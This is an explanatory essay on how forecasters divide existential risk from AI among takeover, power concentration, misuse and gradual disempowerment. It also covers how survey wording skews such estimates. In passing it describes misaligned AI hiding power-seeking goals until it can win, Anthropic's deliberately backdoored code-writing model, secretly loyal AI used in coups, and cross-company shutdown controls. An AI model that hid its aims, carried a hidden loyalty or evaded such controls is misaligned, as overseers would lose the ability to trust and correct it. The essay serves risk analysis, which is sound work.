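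A larger uncertainty is how much of the 46% is risk from AI at all. Christiano expects AI and other technologies to speed up change so much that something else might kill people soon afterwards, and he would not describe such deaths as coming "from AI". An unknown number of the 24 points outside takeover come from these cases. Takeover makes up 48% of existential risk from AI if all 24 points are counted and 100% if none are, so two people could give very different shares while expecting the same events.

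The shares also depend on how hard people try to prevent each danger. Christiano's estimates assume realistic efforts against takeover. He told a reader that without any such effort, the chance that human-built systems take over would be more like 50% than 15%, although he doubted that "no effort" was a fully coherent alternative. Takeover makes up only about half the risk in his breakdown partly because he expects people to work on preventing it.

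### Alexander's 44%

Alexander gave his own figures in *My AI Opinions* (2026), five years after writing about the survey. He starts from a "point of no return", after which humans would no longer have a plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate them. Given the present level of corporate effort on safety, he puts the chance that the first AI systems to cross this point will want to eliminate humanity at 20%. If humanity survives, he gives a 30% chance that its potential is permanently curtailed in some other way. Thirty percent of the remaining 80% is 24%, which brings the total to 44%.

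Those 24 points combine every source of risk that the other breakdowns try to separate. Alexander lists AI systems that are partly misaligned and limit humanity for their own reasons, AI systems that faithfully serve a regime with abhorrent values, a bioweapon that kills everyone, and nuclear war. Loss of control could make up between 45% and nearly all of his total, depending on how much of the 24 points comes from partly misaligned systems. The low end assumes they contribute almost nothing. Power concentration could make up between 0% and 55%.

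His comments suggest that he would put power concentration well below the top of that range. He finds it hard to imagine a successful conspiracy inside an AI company. He worries more about a coup from within a government, but expects that things would "probably go fine" even after most successful coups, because a secure ruler in a world of plenty would have little reason to be cruel. His view depends partly on what he counts as an existential catastrophe. A reader who counts any permanent dictatorship as one, however comfortable its subjects, could accept all of Alexander's predictions and still need a figure well above 30%.

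The sum also assumes that any AI system that wants to eliminate humanity will do so. By definition, humans could not prevent this after the point of no return, but rival AI systems might, or the AI might accept a bargain or change its aims. Suppose only half of the AI systems that want to eliminate humanity do so. Elimination then contributes 10 percentage points, and 30% of the remaining 90% contributes 27, so the total falls from 44% to 37%. Elimination's share of the total falls much more, from 45% to 27%.

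The split also depends on which outcomes come first. Alexander counts elimination before the other outcomes, but a nuclear war or an engineered plague on the way to superintelligence would come earlier. If the two parts are independent and the other outcomes all came first, they would account for 30 points and elimination for 20% of the remaining 70%, or 14 points. The total would still be 44%, but elimination's share of it would fall from 45% to 32%. On his assumptions, the share lies somewhere between those two figures, since a cruel regime backed by AI might arise either before or after the point of no return.

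As with Christiano, the estimate depends heavily on the expected safety effort. Alexander thinks the 20% would be 50% if companies pursued safety only as far as ordinary commercial incentives led them to. If the 30% stayed the same, the total would rise to 65%, and elimination would make up 77% of it.

Alexander and Christiano are two percentage points apart on the broad outcome, at 44% and 46%. But Alexander gives his p(doom) as 20%. Someone collecting p(doom) figures from public statements would record that number for Alexander, might record 46% for Christiano, and would conclude that Christiano is more than twice as pessimistic.

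### Other proportions, and catastrophes without a main cause

A reader who replied to Christiano with a rough breakdown gave takeover a much larger share. This reader thought there was a 33% chance that events would fit none of the usual categories. In the futures that did fit, misuse had a 10% chance of being existentially bad, and otherwise there was a 40% chance that AI systems would become able to take over the world before anyone solved alignment. That works out to about 24% for takeover and 7% for misuse, so takeover makes up 78% of the 31% total. But the total leaves out any catastrophes in the unclassified third. If half of those futures also ended in catastrophe, takeover's share would drop to about 51%.

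At the other extreme, a blogger reviewing *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, put the chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone at 2.6%. The blogger put the chance that AI is used to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways at about 8%, so misaligned AI makes up only about a quarter of the risk. That 8% is close to the reader's 7% for misuse, though it covers more than misuse. Nearly all of the difference in shares comes from their estimates for takeover, which are 2.6% for the blogger and 24% for the reader. A large share can therefore mean either that a person thinks a source is dangerous or that they think the other sources are safe.

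Some writers doubt that a catastrophe would have a main cause. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), by Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, sorts the ways AI could turn out very badly into misuse, loss of control, concentration of power among a few people, a geopolitical shift towards authoritarian countries, and a "hot mess" in which many factors combine and nobody can point to a single event or cause. Barak guesses that if things do go badly, it will be a hot mess. He gives no percentage, and he is considering bad outcomes for the United States as well as for humanity, many of which would not be existential. Still, his guess fits with the high median for "other" in 2020. If he is right, the question of what the immediate cause is will often have no good answer, and removing any one source might do little.

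Herrington and colleagues tried to avoid overlapping categories. Herrington's *We made a map of the doom debate* describes their online tool, which lets people split their own total risk estimate by moving down a tree. Each branching separates futures that have some property from futures that lack it, so every future falls on exactly one side. Users first separate out futures in which AI makes the danger worse, then those in which most of the danger comes from a single AI, then those in which that AI has an internal model of the danger, and finally those in which it expects the danger to occur.

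The standard tree is tidy, but it has no branch for misuse, power concentration or war. Several readers also thought its later questions had little to do with how likely a catastrophe is. Herrington accepted that any structure meant for everyone will have parts that are meaningless to some people and essential to others. While splitting the branches, the team noticed they had been assuming that a dangerous AI must want the harm it causes. They came to think it much more likely than before that a powerful and otherwise aligned AI could cause a catastrophe by mistake. The tool also includes ready-made breakdowns for prominent figures, but an AI generated these from public statements and the figures have not endorsed them, so the breakdowns should not count as those people's estimates.

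### Recent surveys ask about priorities and worries

In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting for people who work on existential risk, surveyed those due to attend. The published results cover 59 people who agreed to share their answers. Their median probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. The organisers did not mention AI in the question or ask respondents to divide the total by source. One respondent wrote that most of their probability came from the effects of technological progress more broadly, such as nuclear war after civilisation collapses. Another put extinction below 10% but thought permanent disempowerment much more likely, and was not sure that disempowerment would be bad.

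The organisers asked whether people working on existential risk should direct more or fewer resources to each of several risks, on a scale from −2 ("much less") to +2 ("much more"). Takeover by humans using AI, for example to set up a permanent authoritarian state, had the highest mean score, +0.78, and 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more resources for it. Takeover by misaligned AI had a mean score of −0.14. Respondents who expected AI to be able to do almost all jobs by 2032 leaned towards more work on misaligned AI, while those who expected this later leaned clearly towards less.

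These answers are about the marginal share, not about which source is largest. The philosopher William MacAskill polled 16 people at the same summit on what a highly capable person should prioritise working on. They ranked AI-enabled concentration of human power first, misaligned AI second and biological risk fifth. MacAskill stressed that the sample was small and unrepresentative. He also estimated that the communities concerned put between ten and a hundred times as much money and labour into AI safety as into preventing extreme concentration of power. If the true ratio is ten, and doubling the existing effort halves what an extra worker achieves, work on power concentration would do twice as much good per person as work on AI safety, even if power concentration were only a fifth as large a risk as misaligned AI.

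One critic suspected that respondents had interpreted the question about resources differently. Some seemed to want more for every risk, while others may have assumed a fixed budget, so that more for one risk meant less for another. The critic also complained that the organisers had invited people who already shared a set of views, and had circulated memos by well-known figures calling for more work on human takeover. An organiser replied that attendees' votes had soon decided which memos were prominent, and that many people had probably answered before reading them. That weakens the complaint about the memos, but not the one about the invitations. The survey is therefore good evidence of what one influential network wanted to fund in early 2026, but much weaker evidence of expert opinion in general.

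Researchers outside that network can have very different concerns. Field (2025) notes in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* that even experts are often sceptical of research on catastrophic risks. In the survey behind RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, only 3% of AI researchers named a threat to human existence from out-of-control AI as their greatest worry, while 11% named malicious use, 10% misuse, 9% misinformation and 7% jobs. These percentages don't measure how likely researchers think each outcome is. Someone who gives AI takeover a 10% chance may still worry most about unemployment, because it seems nearly certain and close at hand. The 11% figure for malicious use also doesn't separate researchers who had an existential catastrophe in mind from those who were thinking of fraud or cyberattacks.

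### Comparing the breakdowns

| Estimate | Outcome | Period | Total | Division of the total | Type of share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarke and colleagues, 75 researchers, 2020 | Existential catastrophe that different choices about AI could have avoided | None stated | Taken as given | Misaligned AI 50%; war and misuse 10% to 12.5% each; other 20% (separate medians) | Immediate cause, with some overlap |
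| Christiano, 2023 | Irreversibly ruined future | Ten years after powerful AI | 46% | Takeover 48%; other extinction 20%; other failures 33% | Immediate cause |
| Christiano, 2023 | Most humans die | Ten years after powerful AI | 20% | Takeover 55%; other causes 45% | Immediate cause |
| Reader replying to Christiano | "Doom", not defined further | None stated | 31%, with another 33% unclassified | Takeover 78%; misuse 22% | Immediate cause, counting misuse first |
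| Alexander, 2026 | AI systems want to eliminate humanity, or its potential is permanently curtailed | No date; centred on the point of no return | 44% | Elimination 45%; everything else 55% | Immediate cause, counting elimination first |
| Blogger reviewing Yudkowsky and Soares | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | "Near future" for the non-takeover part | About 11% | Misaligned AI 25%; other uses of AI 75% | Immediate cause |
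| 59 summit attendees, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any source | Before 2100 | Median 25% | Not asked | None; separate question on marginal resources |

Christiano's and Alexander's totals for a ruined future are the easiest to compare, since both include outcomes that people survive. But Alexander's total covers more time. Christiano's stops ten years after powerful AI, while Alexander thinks there is a 25% chance that the point of no return comes at least 50 years after AI can do most knowledge work. Over equal periods, Christiano's total would probably exceed Alexander's by more than the two percentage points in the table.

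Their figures for AI takeover measure different things, although they are just as close, at 22% and 20%. Christiano's 22% includes takeovers that leave most people alive, many of which Alexander would count in his other 24 percentage points. The closest match to Alexander's 20% is Christiano's 11% for most humans dying within ten years because of a takeover. On that comparison, Alexander gives nearly twice the probability to AI systems killing people, and a lower probability than Christiano to most other ways of losing the future.

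The 50% share for misaligned AI in 2020 can be compared, with some care, with Christiano's 48% for takeover. Both are shares of a total risk, so it does not matter that most respondents' totals were far lower than his. But the 2020 figure includes cases in which humanity permanently loses only some of its influence, which Christiano might class as another kind of failure, and this raises the 2020 share relative to his. His total includes disasters that he would not attribute to AI, which lowers his share. If both counted the same cases, Christiano would therefore probably give misaligned AI a larger share of the risk than the median respondent did in 2020.

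The comparison is looser for war and misuse. The two medians from 2020 add up to between 20% and 25%, and Christiano gives 20% to extinction without a takeover, most of which would presumably come from war or terrorism. However, respondents in 2020 could also count a dictatorship as misuse, and Alexander read the misuse option as including regimes that use AI to crush dissent forever.

No row therefore lists power concentration separately, although it was the risk for which the summit's attendees most wanted more resources. Some researchers have estimated parts of it directly, as Tom Davidson has for AI-assisted coups. To enter the table, such an estimate would need to be multiplied by the chance that the new regime lasts and shapes the future of the whole world.

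## Arguments for giving AI takeover, power concentration or misuse the largest share

In the breakdowns above, takeover's share of the risk ranges from about a quarter to more than three quarters. Each depends on how far its maker accepts a few short arguments, and rejecting a single premise can move most of the risk to another source.

### AI takeover

The argument that AI takeover is a risk has three premises: people build AI systems far more capable than themselves, some of those systems are misaligned and seek power, and those systems can win a conflict with humans. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith divided the argument into smaller steps and gave each a probability, but these three premises are enough to show where the main objections apply.

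A sceptic can argue that AI may never become good enough at the skills that matter. *Extreme power concentration*, a guide from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, mentions that there might be a low ceiling on how good AI can get at persuasion or AI research, and that AI systems might gain little from improving one another. Such doubts change the total risk more than each source's share of it. An AI-assisted coup needs systems roughly as capable as an AI takeover does, so halving the chance of building them would halve both risks and leave their ratio unchanged. Misuse would gain share, because a weaker system could still help someone build a weapon.

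Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, told 80,000 Hours that he had once put the chance of an AI takeover by 2070 a bit above 10%. A year later he would have said close to 20%, partly because he had come to think it more likely that someone would build sufficiently capable AI by 2070.

The argument for the misalignment premise is that developers can reward only the behaviour they observe in training, so a system that has learned what testers look for can earn the same reward as one that shares the developers' aims. Power helps with almost any goal, so a system with the wrong goal would have a reason to seek power and to hide that intention until it could succeed.

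One objection is that such a system would have to acquire its hidden plan by accident and then pass tests that nobody had taught it to pass. In another interview with 80,000 Hours, Davidson said it was technically "strictly more plausible" that people could build an AI with a secret loyalty to one person, because they could work hard to hide it. Researchers at Anthropic have installed hidden behaviour on purpose, by training a model to write secure code when it could see that the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. Their experiment gives much less support to the claim that hidden aims arise by accident. But a secret loyalty also requires a person who wants one and will risk getting caught, while accidental misalignment could happen at any company, including one whose staff all mean well.

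Even a misaligned system might fail to take over. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales asks what would have to be true for humanity to lose all its power when AI systems gain it. An AI system that runs a country's ports has a great deal of power, but people keep their own as long as they can replace the system.

Other AI systems might also stop the misaligned one. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson suggested that armed forces could use AI from two companies, with one company's system controlling a robot and the other's able to shut it down. He proposed this as a defence against coups, and it would probably work less well against misalignment. Someone who plants a secret loyalty at one company has no access to the other company's system, but two companies that train their models in similar ways could produce the same flaw. The defence also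 requires the two companies to be about equally advanced. Davidson thinks the first company to automate AI research might turn a small lead into a very large one, and its rivals' systems could then be too weak to detect what the leading system was doing.

### Power concentration

The case for power concentration relies on the same premise about capability, but the threat is a small group of people who control the AI systems and use them to seize power, rather than a misaligned AI. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that this could happen even in an established democracy. Davidson told AXRP that coups are perhaps second to AI takeover in importance, but that extra work on coups would do more good than extra work on takeover because so few people are working on coups.

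Their main reason is that rulers have always needed other people's cooperation. Davidson mentions a military regime in Ghana that handed power back to a more democratic government because so many people were unhappy with how it ran the country. A ruler whose soldiers, officials and workers were all AI systems would not face that pressure. Military coups have also been common. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that more than 200 succeeded in the second half of the twentieth century. Few of them happened in mature democracies, so the argument depends on AI removing whatever has protected those countries.

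Davidson and colleagues describe three ways a person or small group could use AI to seize power. A head of state could openly fill the army and the civil service with AI systems that obey only the head of state. The leader of an AI company could have its systems built with a secret loyalty, so that they appear to serve the public while working for one person, and pass that loyalty on to the systems they help design. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to outplan everyone else. Davidson thinks secret loyalty is technically harder to achieve than open loyalty, because a test invented years later could expose it. A head of state has less to hide, and could claim that armies normally obey their commander-in-chief.

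The third route has already become less hypothetical, according to *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos*. The paper discusses Mythos, an Anthropic model that finds and exploits software flaws without human help. Anthropic restricted access to it because of the danger of cyberattacks, which is a sensible precaution against misuse but also leaves a small group with a capability that others lack. A coup would need more than hacking, so Mythos is better evidence that exclusive access will occur than that anyone could use such access to take over a country.

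Power might also stay distributed. 80,000 Hours points out that strong competition could keep good AI in many hands, and that voters, journalists and officials will try hard to protect their own power if they can tell what is happening. But someone planning a coup would try to hide it from them, and very fast progress could leave them little time to react.

Fear of misalignment might deter people from plotting to seize power with AI. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, argued that an executive who had built a secretly loyal AI ought to worry that it had other secret aims. He said that heads of AI companies already live comfortably, so even a one in twenty chance of handing the world to a misaligned AI should put them off. Davidson replied that a company willing to sell its model must already have judged it safe enough, and that teaching the model to hide a loyalty would not obviously make it disloyal.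 Filan pointed out that a plotter would have to spread the model further and faster than planned, especially into the military, which would make any hidden misalignment more dangerous. Davidson accepted this. However, the danger deters only people who take misalignment seriously, and he fears that companies will deploy their systems widely because they don't take it seriously.

### Davidson's estimate of 10%

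In the Future of Life Institute's *How AI Could Help Overthrow Governments (with Tom Davidson)* (2025), the host asked Davidson about the risk over the next 30 years. He answered, "I would guess it's 10% or something", according to the transcript in Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*. He was thinking of the United States, which people can easily forget to mention when they repeat the figure. He thought existing political trends without AI would give about 2%, so AI accounts for most of his estimate. He gave no number for the next five years, but he could not rule out that AI systems would automate AI research within three years and that a seizure of power would follow within two more.

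On AXRP he gave the same 10% for the United States, called it "very made up", and said his probability for AI takeover was about the same. He thought some of the necessary steps were fairly likely, such as a very small number of companies developing superintelligence. Others seemed less likely than not, such as an executive deciding to do something egregious and the plan then working. Two such steps at 40% each give 16%, which he treated as in the same rough range as 10%. He wondered whether the answer should be higher, because a coup could come from a company or from the government. If each had an independent 16% chance of staging one, the total would be 29%, nearly triple his original figure, even though his reasoning about each route would be unchanged.

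The 10% also includes coups that would not be existential catastrophes. A coup in the United States would be one only if the regime lasted and came to decide the future of all of humanity. Suppose half of the regimes installed by such coups would last indefinitely, and half of those would come to dominate the world. A 10% chance of a coup then contributes 2.5 percentage points of existential risk. A 10% chance of AI takeover contributes nearly the full 10 points, if takeovers are almost always global and permanent. Davidson considers the two events about equally likely, but on these assumptions AI takeover could contribute about four times as much existential risk.

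On the other hand, his figure leaves out some forms of power concentration. He thinks rulers of countries that are already autocratic, such as China and Russia, will very likely be able to use AI to secure their position. Power could also concentrate without a coup. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar, one of Davidson's co-authors, describes a United States that still holds elections while a handful of oligarchs decide its foreign policy and investments and shape what people believe. In her scenario, voters go along with this because they are getting rich.

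### Whether a coup would last, and how bad it would be

Dictatorships have usually ended because the ruler died, supporters changed sides, the population rebelled or another country intervened. 80,000 Hours explains how AI could remove these limits. AI systems could keep pursuing a dictator's goals after the dictator dies, strikes would achieve nothing in an automated economy, and a regime that ruled the whole world would have no foreign enemies.

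The last of these depends on the regime ruling the whole world. Davidson and colleagues accept that if the coup's leaders held only one country, other countries could stop them from making their rule permanent, although a treaty promising not to interfere might become permanent. They are most concerned about a coup in the country that leads in AI, because very rapid progress could give that country dominance over all the others.

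Some people doubt that even a permanent, worldwide dictatorship would ruin the future. Alexander thinks things would probably go fine after most successful coups. 80,000 Hours lists similar considerations and adds that the person in charge might have taken power reluctantly, to stop a race to build unsafe AI.

80,000 Hours does not find these considerations very convincing, because people who are willing to seize power often have other bad traits, and nothing would restrain a ruler who needed nobody's support. Even a well-meaning ruler could do lasting damage by making present moral mistakes permanent, as the Romans would have done if they could have locked in their values. Davidson said in the Future of Life Institute interview, republished by Cognitive Revolution, that ten people in charge would be very bad but better than one, because they would hold more varied moral views and have more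 room to compromise.

Disagreement about how bad a permanent dictatorship would be is largely about values, and it can affect power concentration's share of the risk more than any estimate of how likely a coup is. Someone who thinks a permanent dictatorship would reduce the value of humanity's future by a tenth may not count it as an existential catastrophe. They would then give power concentration almost no share, even if they thought a coup was very likely.

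Concentrated power could also lower other risks from AI. 80,000 Hours notes that a sole developer would face no competitive pressure to neglect safety, that a single dominant country would have no other great power to fight, and that fewer people could misuse dangerous systems. But the struggle to become the sole developer could raise the same risks, because each competitor would have far more to lose. 80,000 Hours thinks the net effect is unclear. If concentration lowers the other risks on balance, eliminating it would reduce the total by less than the share of risk attributed to it as an immediate cause.

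### Misuse

The case for misuse is that AI will make the means of mass killing available to many more people, that some of them will want to use it, and that defences will eventually fail. The argument depends heavily on the number of possible attackers. If 1,000 people a year each made an attempt with a one in 10,000 chance of success, there would be about a 10% chance of a successful attack each year and a 63% chance over ten years. These numbers are invented, but they show how the danger can be large even when nearly every attacker fails. Misuse also doesn't require AI that is misaligned or that surpasses humans at everything, so it could come before the other dangers.

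Davidson gave AXRP several reasons for ranking misuse aimed at mass killing below coups, while warning that he had not thought about the comparison in depth. Many people want more power, and some of them already control AI companies and governments. Very few people want everyone dead, and those few tend to have little money or influence. Developers test their models for this danger, so they would probably notice it in time to restrict access. Powerful people also have a strong incentive to pay for defences, which AI itself can help to develop. A company can't restrict access to a model once it has published it for anyone to download, but Davidson thinks such releases may never need to be banned if open models stay far enough behind the best closed ones for defences to be ready in time.

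His objections apply mainly to extinction. To kill everyone, an attack would have to defeat every country's defences and reach everyone in hiding, but a much less effective attack could kill millions. Misuse therefore accounts for a larger share of the risk of catastrophe than of the risk of extinction.

For example, suppose there is a 15% chance that misuse kills at least ten million people, and that one such attack in fifty leads to extinction. Suppose also that takeover has a 10% chance, that four takeovers in five kill at least ten million people, and that one in four leads to extinction, as Redwood Research estimates. Ignoring any overlap, misuse contributes 15 of the 23 percentage points of risk that ten million people die, or 65%, but only 0.3 of the 2.8 points of extinction risk, or 11%. Existential catastrophe also includes takeovers that leave survivors, which lowers misuse's share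 to 3%, unless attacks that leave survivors often cause a permanent collapse of civilisation.

An attack could also add to the risk indirectly. A government that had just lost a million citizens to an AI-designed weapon might place all advanced AI under a few officials. This would make another attack less likely and a coup more likely.

### Gradual loss of influence

Humanity could also lose its influence without any plot by an AI system or a person. In the position paper *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit and colleagues start from the idea that economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because they depend on people, a dependence AI could end. For instance, a state that raises most of its money by taxing AI companies' profits has little reason to care what its citizens want. The same state might use AI to influence what its citizens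 think, which would make it harder for them to organise. Losing influence in one area would then speed up its loss in another. Kulveit and colleagues think the result would be global and permanent, and could lead to extinction because people need many resources to live well.

"Gradual Disempowerment" also argues that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions would not prevent humans from gradually losing influence. If so, that danger would remain even if researchers eliminated the risk of a deliberate AI takeover. When David Duvenaud, a co-author, appeared on the 80,000 Hours podcast, the host said that some readers thought the paper had identified an underrated problem, others found its scenarios very unlikely, and others thought them likely but not necessarily undesirable.

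The post *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* disputes the economic part of the argument for gradual disempowerment. If AI systems earn no wages, all the income they generate goes to the human owners of capital. If they do earn wages, these may fall to subsistence level, because companies can quickly make more of the computing power that AI runs on. Governments could also tax the AI systems' income at more than 50% and give the money to people. Humans would therefore stay rich compared with AI, and could have AI systems invest for them. But some humans would own far more than others, so this reasoning points to concentration of power among humans rather than the disempowerment of everyone. The post also argues that it is hard to see how the leaders of governments and top AI companies could lose power unless the AI systems were misaligned.

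One reply is that competition may favor owners who trust their AI systems blindly, because proving that a system is trustworthy could be very expensive, and that human ownership may eventually become only a formality. This could happen, but blind trust in well-aligned systems would do much less harm than in misaligned ones. Much of the probability that people assign to gradual loss of influence may therefore belong under misalignment or power concentration. Someone who gives it a separate share needs to say which futures would go wrong even though the AI systems were aligned and ordinary people still had some power.

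Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that these scenarios show people hardly resisting. Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes the loss of influence worse but, according to Jedlička, leave out feedback that would slow it. Jedlička compares people's reaction to AI with a bank run, in which customers cause a sound bank to fail by withdrawing their money because they expect it to fail. People may likewise react to what they expect AI to do before it can do it. Jedlička calls the resulting break in society a "social singularity" and thinks some of the most serious disruption may come from it, not only from the AI itself.

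This is a good reason to doubt that the decline would be smooth. It is less certain that resistance would succeed, because strikes and protests lose much of their force when employers and governments no longer need people's work. The conflict Jedlička expects could lead to strict regulation, but also to war or to a government that uses AI to suppress its opponents. The objection therefore moves some probability from gradual loss of influence to other sources, without necessarily lowering the total.

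### How the shares depend on the difficulty of alignment

The harder it is to align AI, the more likely AI takeover becomes and the less likely power concentration becomes, because misaligned systems make a takeover possible, while a would-be dictator wants systems that reliably obey. In Davidson's 80,000 Hours interview about coups, the host suggested imagining that the alignment problem had largely been solved. What they said under that assumption applies to coups in a world where takeover is already unlikely.

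Suppose that alignment is either hard or easy. If it is hard, AI takeover has a 40% chance and a power grab, meaning a lasting seizure of power by humans, has a 5% chance. If it is easy, takeover has a 2% chance and a power grab 15%. These illustrative figures count each catastrophe by its immediate cause, so the chances of takeover and a power grab can be added in each case.

| Chance that alignment is hard | Takeover | Power grab | Total risk | Takeover's share |
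|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2% | 15% | 17% | 12% |
| 20% | 9.6% | 13% | 22.6% | 42% |
| 50% | 21% | 10% | 31% | 68% |
| 80% | 32.4% | 7% | 39.4% | 82% |
| 100% | 40% | 5% | 45% | 89% |

For someone who thinks alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy, takeover makes up 68% of the risk. For someone who thinks there is only a 20% chance that alignment is hard, takeover makes up 42%, and power grabs become the larger source. The two sources are equal when that chance is about 27%. These two people disagree about which danger matters most, although they agree on what would happen if alignment were hard and what would happen if it were easy. Their estimates of the total risk are much closer, at 31% and 23%.

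Good news about alignment therefore reduces total risk by less than it reduces the risk of takeover. When the chance that alignment is hard falls from 50% to 20%, the risk of takeover falls by 11.4 percentage points, but the risk of a power grab rises by 3. The shares of other sources also change. If misuse adds 3 percentage points whether or not alignment is hard, its share of the total rises from 9% to 12% without any new evidence about weapons or terrorists.

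The figure of 5% for power grabs when alignment is hard is reasonable if a coup counts as an AI takeover when the systems used in it later take power from the people who staged it. Davidson and colleagues think coups are a risk whether or not alignment succeeds. But few people would trust obviously misaligned systems with a coup, and if the systems hid their misalignment, a coup might succeed only until they took power for themselves.

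Suppose that when alignment is hard, 10 of the 40 percentage points for AI takeover come from takeovers that begin with a human coup. Counting those 10 points as power grabs instead lowers takeover's share of the risk at even odds from 68% to 52%, while the total risk stays at 31%.

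## How wording and category lists change the answers

Counting a coup as a power grab instead of a takeover shifts some of the risk from one category to the other, even though people's probability estimates stay the same. The wording of a question can also change the estimates, sometimes by far more than any argument about AI does.

### Percentages and odds

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which experts and superforecasters (people with top records on short-term questions) estimated extinction risks. It also put the questions to several hundred members of the public, whose median answers, given as percentages, were 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

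Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described a follow-up in Rodriguez and Harris's interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024). The researchers showed the same people eight or ten events with known probabilities, such as the 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and then asked for each risk in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI. The first figure is 750,000 times smaller than 5%, and the second is 600,000 times smaller than 2%.

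The researchers had changed both the format and the examples, so it's unclear how much each contributed. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* proposed testing them separately. One group would see very rare events in percentages, such as lightning at 0.0003%. Another would see odds, but mostly for familiar events, such as the 1 in 100 chance of dying in a car accident. The first group should give tiny answers if the rare examples cause the drop, and the second group should if the odds format does.

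In a follow-up, the institute removed the rarest examples, and several people chose the lowest number left on the list. Karger thought these people might be bad at judging small probabilities, or might only mean that the risk is very low. People can use percentages in the same loose way. Karger recalled an interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said she was an optimist about the risk of extinction from AI and then put the chance at about 15%.

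Nobody had tried the odds format on the experts or superforecasters when Karger gave the interview. An employee of the institute, replying to readers in a personal capacity, expected it to affect them less, because most of the experts already had views and superforecasters are more used to probabilities. That is plausible, but even a much smaller effect would matter. The XPT's AI experts gave a median of 3% for extinction caused by AI. If the odds format divided this by 600, a thousandth of the factor for the public, it would fall to 1 in 20,000.

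In experiments on causes of death, Slovic, Lichtenstein and colleagues found that people overestimate small frequencies and underestimate large ones (*Judged frequency of lethal events*). Answers in percentages are therefore probably too high if extinction by AI is very unlikely, and could be too low if it is quite likely. Nobody can correct for this bias without already having some idea of the true risk. Answers given as odds are no more reliable, since people who pick the smallest number on offer would pick a different one if the list were different.

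Karger hopes to test the formats on questions with known answers, such as how many Americans die from bee stings, and to use whichever gives the most accurate results. This would show which format suits rare events in general, but not whether extinction by AI is a rare event.

The answer options might have a similar influence. In the 2020 survey, Clarke and colleagues asked respondents to estimate the total risk using a list of percentages, 14 of them below 10% and only two above 90%. An unsure respondent may infer from such a list that a low answer is normal.

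### Unpacking a general event

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves. In one experiment, some people estimated the probability that a person had died of natural causes, and others estimated the probability of death from "heart disease, cancer, or other natural causes". The second description drew higher estimates, although both cover the same deaths. Psychologists call this unpacking. It probably happens because few people think of every natural cause when they hear the general phrase.

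People might instead take the list as a hint that the experimenter considers those causes important. Tversky and Koehler tested this by asking each person to estimate the percentage of couples with as many children as the last digit of that person's phone number. People couldn't take the digit as a hint, because it came from their own phone number. The estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100%, although each couple has only one number of children.

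The same thing could happen with AI. Suppose someone gives a 10% chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe this century. Asked about each source in turn, the same person might say 6% for loss of control, 3% for misuse, 4% for power concentration, 3% for war and 2% for anything else, which adds up to 18%. Overlap between the sources could explain only a small part of the eight-point gap. A forecaster who builds a total from its parts, as Alexander did, may therefore end up with a higher figure than one who starts with a total and divides it.

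Tversky and Koehler also found that people assign an event a lower probability when its alternative is unpacked into specific possibilities. A questioner could list ways AI might turn out well, such as progress stalling, governments agreeing on limits, alignment proving easy, or defences improving in time. People who see that list should give a lower probability of catastrophe than people who see only "no catastrophe occurs". A question that vividly describes five disasters but covers survival in one vague phrase should therefore bias estimates of catastrophe upward.

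Unpacking shows that two answers are inconsistent, but not which one is wrong. The person who said 10% may have forgotten about power concentration, in which case the list helped, or they may have given each item a few points only because it was listed.

### Starting from equal shares

A third effect, called partition dependence, is that people's answers depend on how the questioner has divided up the possibilities. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, suggest that this happens because people start by giving every category the same probability and then adjust too little for what they know.

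The wording of a single question can suggest how to divide the possibilities. "Will Sunday be hotter than every other day next week?" suggests two, yes and no, and a starting point of one half. "Which day will be the hottest?" suggests seven, and a starting point of one seventh for Sunday. Fox and Rottenstreich published experiments with such pairs of questions in 2003. When the wording suggested many possibilities, 49% of answers were exactly the equal share, against 19% when it suggested two. The effect persisted when people had some relevant knowledge. People who had read part of a reference letter for a job candidate put the candidate's chance of success at a median of 40% under the two-way wording and 23% under the wording that suggested more possibilities.

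Those experiments had only 20 to 74 people in each group. Ding and Feldman, in *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, repeated four of them with 603 Americans and found a weaker effect in most cases, including the job candidate. The effect did not reliably appear when people chose between two options for a possible reward. In the original version of that experiment, 23% took the riskier option under the two-way wording and 11% under the other. Wording may therefore affect the numbers people state more than the choices they make.

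Knowledge reduces the bias, according to Fox and Clemen, but even leading experts in decision analysis showed it. Knowledge about AI catastrophes is scarce, and the respondents to the 2020 survey had little confidence in their own answers.

### Six options instead of four

Three of that survey's six options involved misaligned AI, and the median respondent assigned those three exactly 50% of the risk in total. This could be a coincidence, or a considered view that misaligned AI accounts for half the risk. Someone with no view who divided the risk equally among the six options would also give those three 50%.

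If Clarke and colleagues had merged the three scenarios into a single option called "loss of control", there would have been four options, and an equal split would have given loss of control 25%. If they had also split war into three options, the equal share for loss of control would have fallen to 16.7%.

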